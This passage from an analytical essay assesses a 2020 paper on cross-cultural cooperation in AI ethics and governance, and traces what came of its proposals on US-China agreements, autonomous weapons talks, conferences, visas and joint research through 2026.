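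The two texts also differ in how strict their requirements are. Under the European text, AI "must be fair", while under the Chinese text it should remove prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". The European text makes transparency a strict requirement, whereas under the Chinese text developers should keep improving it. An auditor could therefore fail a system under the European wording and pass the same system under the Chinese wording.

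Fung and Etienne trace these differences to a Confucian belief in virtuous government and an Enlightenment concern for the individual. Their comparison of the texts is more convincing than this explanation. A one-party state has an obvious motive for keeping its own access to data, with or without a Confucian tradition. They also mention that people in Japan, which has a similar Buddhist and Confucian heritage, trust their government less than people in many EU countries do, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on Confucian deference. They don't think the differences rule out cooperation. They call the two texts complementary, recommend that countries adopt both, and want international standards bodies to lead, partly because AI researchers everywhere share the same scientific training.

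Ess is more comfortable with one norm that has several meanings. His model is Aristotle's observation that the word "healthy" has different but related meanings. An apple is healthy because it contributes to health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. Similarly, privacy can belong mainly to the individual in Germany and the United States, and mainly to the family or group in China and Thailand. Ess helped apply this approach in ethics guidelines for internet researchers. Norway restricts recording in public places more tightly than the United States does, but researchers could see both rules as ways of respecting what people expect.

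In 2009 Wong objected that this kind of pluralism sets too few limits. Unless people can say which shared points of reference are legitimate, they can present contradictory practices as versions of the same norm. Wong later added that it could be used to justify clear evils, which Ess concedes is possible. Ess relies on practical judgement, which people develop through practice and which can correct its own mistakes, and he accepts that people must sometimes take a stand. Such judgement may be enough for a voluntary association of researchers, who can talk through a difficult case. But a government criticised for its surveillance has a strong incentive to describe that surveillance as a local interpretation of privacy, and much less incentive to learn from its mistakes.

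Wong (2020) discusses this danger in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*. Malign actors can excuse violating a value by claiming that the local culture lacks it or upholds a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. The warning applies to any plan that leaves each culture to interpret shared norms for itself, though the commentary is not a reply to ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues. Wong still wants culture to carry more weight in the human rights approach to AI.

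When parties adopt a norm, they can make it less vague by naming some practices it forbids. A ban on using facial recognition to sort people by ethnicity, for example, would leave much less open to interpretation than "respect privacy." Governments will find it harder to agree on such specific rules, but that difficulty suggests the rules would restrict what they can do.

### What governments have agreed

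Since 2020, governments have agreed most easily on AI texts that do not bind them. UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, when the United States was not a member. In 2023, China, the United States and more than two dozen other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Neither is legally binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but China took no part in the negotiations, and parties need not apply it to national security.

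The clearest agreement between the United States and China came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in its own written account of the meeting. The statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and does not define "control". It probably required little new commitment, since the United States had already committed in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keeping a human involved in such decisions. Neither side had to set aside a disagreement over values, because both want to avoid a nuclear war that nobody chose.

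The 2026 talks produced less written agreement. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

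None of this binds either country. The Chinese phrase covers AI in general, while Bessent's remark covers only military decisions. With no agreed text, outsiders can't tell whether the two governments made the same commitment for different reasons or made different commitments.

These cases show that rivals can find common ground on AI. They are poor evidence that people with different values can agree on the same rules for different reasons, because where a motive is visible, both sides share it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues call safety and security fundamental to cultures worldwide, and they expected agreement to be easier on threats to them. If so, the most promising agreements rest on a shared value, which is closer to Wong's 2009 proposal to look for values that hold across cultures and build on those.

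### When an AI system has to act on the values

Near the end of their article, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues consider AI with greater-than-human general intelligence, which its designers might have to align with human values to avoid catastrophe. They write that this would "greatly increase the importance and urgency of reaching global consensus on shared values". Earlier, they suggest that overlapping consensus on norms may matter much more than agreement on fundamental values. They do not explain how the two remarks fit together.

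The likely explanation is that agreements without a shared theory leave the hard cases for people to settle later. A very capable system that acted quickly and across borders would encounter those cases before any court or diplomat did. If American and Chinese negotiators had agreed only that the system should be fair, it would apply whatever idea of fairness its developers had built into it, intentionally or not.

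The authors add that designers will also need ways for systems to respect values that people do not share. This leaves some room for their original approach. Governments could agree that humans must be able to stop or correct such a system, or that nobody should build one yet, while still disagreeing about what it should value. They would have to face that disagreement when someone had to decide what the system should aim for.

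## What did the authors propose, and what came of it?

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give academics the leading role because they think academics can talk more openly with foreigners than people in government or industry. Two scholars can also work together productively even if each strongly criticises the other's government. The questions the paper leaves open, such as which misperceptions do the most harm, also need research. The argument fits some countries better than others, because a Chinese scholar who criticised Beijing's surveillance in front of foreigners would take a bigger risk than a British scholar who criticised London's. The authors don't discuss this.

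### The four recommendations

The authors first propose joint research. In a comparative foresight exercise, for example, researchers from several cultures would compare what people in each hope for and fear from AI. The authors want the hopes to get attention as well as the fears, because building a common vision could expose differences within values that everyone claims to hold. Researchers would also test claims about cultural difference against evidence, identify which issues need global rules, and look in other fields for cases where people agreed on a standard while disagreeing about ethics. They could also design ways to share data and expertise on AI safety. Experts from developing countries would help study AI's effects there, so that local knowledge guides its introduction.

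The authors also want scholars to translate more papers and policy documents. Many leading Asian researchers read English, but far fewer Western ones read Chinese or Japanese. In 2017, for example, the Chinese company Tencent published a book on AI strategy with a deep analysis of ethics and governance, but it received little coverage in English. For the most important documents, the authors want several good translations, so that readers can compare them and notice nuances like those in the disputed line of China's 2017 AI plan. They add that translation also encourages cooperation by showing respect.

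"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" proposes that leading conferences on AI and AI ethics alternate between continents. This would spread the cost of travel, stop any one country's visa rules from always excluding the same people, and bring in local organisers, who might run events in more than one language.

Finally, the authors propose that universities set up joint or exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdocs. Programmes such as Schwarzman Scholars already supported exchanges between the United States and China, but the authors knew of only one fellowship devoted to AI ethics and governance, at the Berggruen Institute's China centre. They also endorse proposals by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, for faster and simpler visas. They stress that these should cover people who work on ethics and governance, whom visa rules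 don't always count as skilled technology workers.

Universities could do most of this without permission from anyone, which is a strength of the plan. Visas are the exception.

### How experts might influence governments

The authors expect this work to affect policy through what the political scientist Peter Haas called epistemic communities, networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem. Officials often don't know what a technical problem requires, so they turn to experts. If experts in several countries explain the problem the same way, their governments are more likely to choose compatible policies.

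The paper gives two historical examples. During the Cold War, arms control specialists helped the United States and the Soviet Union see nuclear weapons as a shared problem. American strategists had argued that each side would be safer if neither could hope to escape retaliation, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The other example is the ozone layer. Scientists and environmental officials helped coordinate national policies on the chemicals destroying it, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict those chemicals.

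The authors use these cases to answer the objection that experts cannot influence powerful states and companies. Both cases are successes, so they show that experts can have influence but not how often they do. After the Second World War, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb wanted international control of nuclear energy. Robert Oppenheimer helped to draft a plan for it, but the talks failed and the arms race went ahead. The experts in the two successful cases also had an easier task because neither superpower wanted a nuclear war, and the big chemical companies could hope to sell substitutes for the banned products. In AI, many governments and companies think they would lose by holding back.

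The authors leave this problem to later research, although the rest of their plan depends on solving it. They hope the research will also show the limits of what academics can do.

### The examples from AI

The paper's more recent examples come from AI, and they look less encouraging than they did in 2020. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage for the Pentagon. Some resigned, and over 1,000 scholars and researchers signed an open letter in support. Google then said it would not renew the contract or bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. It also published principles that ruled out building weapons and certain kinds of surveillance.

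The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. By the end of 2022 Google had won a share of the successor to the cloud contract, and on 4 February 2025 it dropped the pledges, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) recounts. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), Google instead promised due diligence to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google executives defended the change partly by pointing to global competition for leadership in AI, so the race narrative helped to undo one of the paper's main examples of successful pressure. The campaign worked for several years, but its influence came from employees whom Google did not want to lose, rather than from expert agreement,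 and could last only while employees had that leverage.

Campaigners also did much to start the United Nations talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, on weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. When ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote, 28 countries supported a ban. China opposed the use of such weapons but not their development, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed any ban. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since binding rules could fall short of a ban, but support has plainly grown.

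The outcome has changed much less. On 20 November 2026, the convention's review conference gave government experts until 2028 to continue drafting a text, but did not agree to negotiate a new protocol, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The conference left the experts to recommend whether the text should be binding. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can hold up the others.

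The paper mentions that the same body hosted negotiations on banning landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Only blinding lasers were banned there. Supporters of the other two bans gave up on consensus and wrote separate treaties, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Campaigners against autonomous weapons could do the same, but the major military powers would probably stay out of their treaty, as they have with the nuclear ban.

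The authors' best example is the European Commission's 2020 white paper on regulating AI, which drew heavily on the work of a group of 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society. The authors predicted that principles like the group's would become the basis for binding rules, which happened when the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. However, the Commission had appointed the group and wanted to regulate, so the experts did not have to persuade a reluctant government. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The authors acknowledge that all 52 experts were European, and infer foreign influence from the overlap between principles published in different regions. But experts in different places might well write similar principles because they faced similar problems or had read the same few documents.

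### Workshops and translations

The paper's influence is easiest to see in its authors' own workshops, although the first came before the paper. Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh chaired the third in 2022. Its stated aims repeat the paper's concerns about distrust between cultures and the difficulty of coordinating across regions, and the panel discussed common values, risky uses of AI and how to build an inclusive network. According to *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop*, the speakers included the chairman of Russia's commission on AI ethics, who also worked for Sberbank, and a member of UNESCO's Beijing office who had helped negotiate its recommendation on AI. A network of experts could reach governments through such people. But none of the nine speakers was listed as coming from China, and the workshop is not evidence that they changed any policy.

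The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held an online dialogue on AI with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in September 2020. Participants discussed how Chinese and Western principles differ. For example, the Beijing AI Principles emphasize harmony, which is absent from Western ones. The summary of the dialogue mentions the China-UK centre to which most of the paper's authors belonged, and joint work with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. The authors or their colleagues may therefore have had some influence on the event, but it was part of an existing series between the two academies, which would probably have discussed AI anyway.

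Most of the translation work did not result from the paper, which praised projects that already existed, such as Jeff Ding's translations of Chinese writing on AI and Brian Tse's Chinese version of OpenAI's charter. The later project closest to the paper's proposal is a glossary that gives parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. American and Chinese experts published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. It commits neither government to anything, but officials can use it to check whether they mean the same thing by a word before they argue about it. It may also be more useful than another translation, because software can now produce a readable English version of a Chinese document in seconds but can't show which of two possible meanings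 a ministry intended.

### Conferences and sanctions

The main machine learning conferences now move between regions much as the authors hoped. They had looked forward to two meetings that the pandemic moved online, the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Ethiopia and the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. Both conferences later met in the same regions. ICLR met in Rwanda in 2023, then in Vienna, Singapore and Rio de Janeiro, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *International Conference on Learning Representations*. The Rwandan meeting drew 3,758 people from 73 countries, nearly as many countries as the larger Vienna meeting the next year, which drew 6,533 people from 79.

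ICML (2026) reported that 20,456 people attended its July 2026 conference in Seoul in person. Huang, Mairal and colleagues announced in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* that the next one will be in Rio. The conference on AI, Ethics and Society, which the paper had singled out for always meeting in the United States, chose Malmö, Sweden, for 2026, according to AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2024). Organisers had begun to move their conferences before the paper recommended it, as its own examples show. Neither ICLR nor ICML held its main meeting in China between 2022 and 2026, although much of the paper is about cooperation with China.

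A dispute in 2026 showed that holding a conference abroad doesn't exempt its organisers from their own country's laws. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) had chosen Sydney for its main meeting that December. On 23 March its organisers published a handbook with a link to a broad American sanctions database, which implied that they would reject papers from Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. The foundation that runs NeurIPS is in California, so it has to obey American law wherever the meeting is held.

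The organisers withdrew the rule four days later. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, apologised, and explained that the law required a much narrower restriction. By then the China Association for Science and Technology had stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference. Baptista reported for Reuters that the association would instead support domestic conferences, or foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese academics".

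Even after the apology, the association refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2026 when assessing scientists' work, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). One Chinese scientist said many colleagues would not submit papers for fear of seeming "politically incorrect". The association and other national bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make them more competitive. A misunderstanding had caused mistrust, consistent with the paper's thesis, but correcting it within a week did not restore trust. The error had reminded Chinese researchers that American law could exclude them.

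Some researchers go further than the paper and call for the foundation itself to leave American jurisdiction, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The same article quotes Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor in London who has never attended NeurIPS, partly because of the time an American visa application takes. Alternating continents would help him, but a researcher at a sanctioned institution would need the foundation to move or the law to change.

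### Visas and exchanges

The recommendation for exchange programmes was the worst timed of the four. Two weeks after publication, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas if they had ties to institutions that the US government linked to China's military. His administration had already started the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. Gabbott cites a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists in which more than 42% of those of Chinese descent in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them.

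These pressures affect the informal contacts the paper relies on. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Another professor, at an American public university, now finds it very hard to attract applicants from Tsinghua or Peking. Politicians decided who could travel and whom to investigate, so academics could not always cooperate where politicians would not.

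Chinese researchers have not abandoned America, though. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe an enduring American strength in AI that depends on Chinese talent. But the 2020 paper's authors wanted exchange students to return home with colleagues in both countries, which a Chinese scientist who settles in America does not do.

### Research across the divide

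Joint papers are a broader measure of cooperation, but far more of them cover technical AI research than ethics or governance. Stanford counted about 9,660 papers in 2021 with authors at both American and Chinese institutions, the South China Morning Post reported. That was down from more than 10,000 in 2020 but still about five times as many as in 2010. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025. They place the peak of international collaboration between 2017 and 2021, followed by a "strategic bifurcation" into networks centred on China and the United States. Zhang told The Wire China that American and Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025) gives the same peak year for critical technologies in general.

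By some measures, joint work was therefore already declining when the authors wrote. The decline shows that nobody adopted their proposals widely enough to reverse it, but not that the proposals were bad. The joint share may also have fallen partly because Chinese researchers have published much more since 2020, which would make papers written with Americans a smaller part of the total even if their number held steady.

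The United States and China also started from a high level of collaboration. They had produced more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Losing such work could be harmful, since the two countries' AI research has more impact when they work together, according to *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024). Britain is China's second most frequent partner, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. A British-Chinese team like the paper's is therefore a sensible place to start, but it cannot make up for the loss of contact between the two leading powers.

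Contact on AI safety, by contrast, has increased. Since October 2023, leading scientists from China and the West have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, first at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing meeting in 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including helping to build biological weapons and launching cyberattacks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists. Like ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, they cited scientific cooperation during the Cold War as a precedent.

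This is the closest thing in AI to the epistemic community that the paper describes, and it began with threats to safety and security, where the authors expected agreement to be easiest. But the organisers could have had the idea without the paper, since they already had Cold War scientific meetings as a model and the rapid progress of AI made the work urgent. Chinese officials attended the Beijing meeting, which Hi-Network took as a sign of tacit government support. Their presence let the scientists speak directly to the government, though it may also have limited what the Chinese participants felt free to say.
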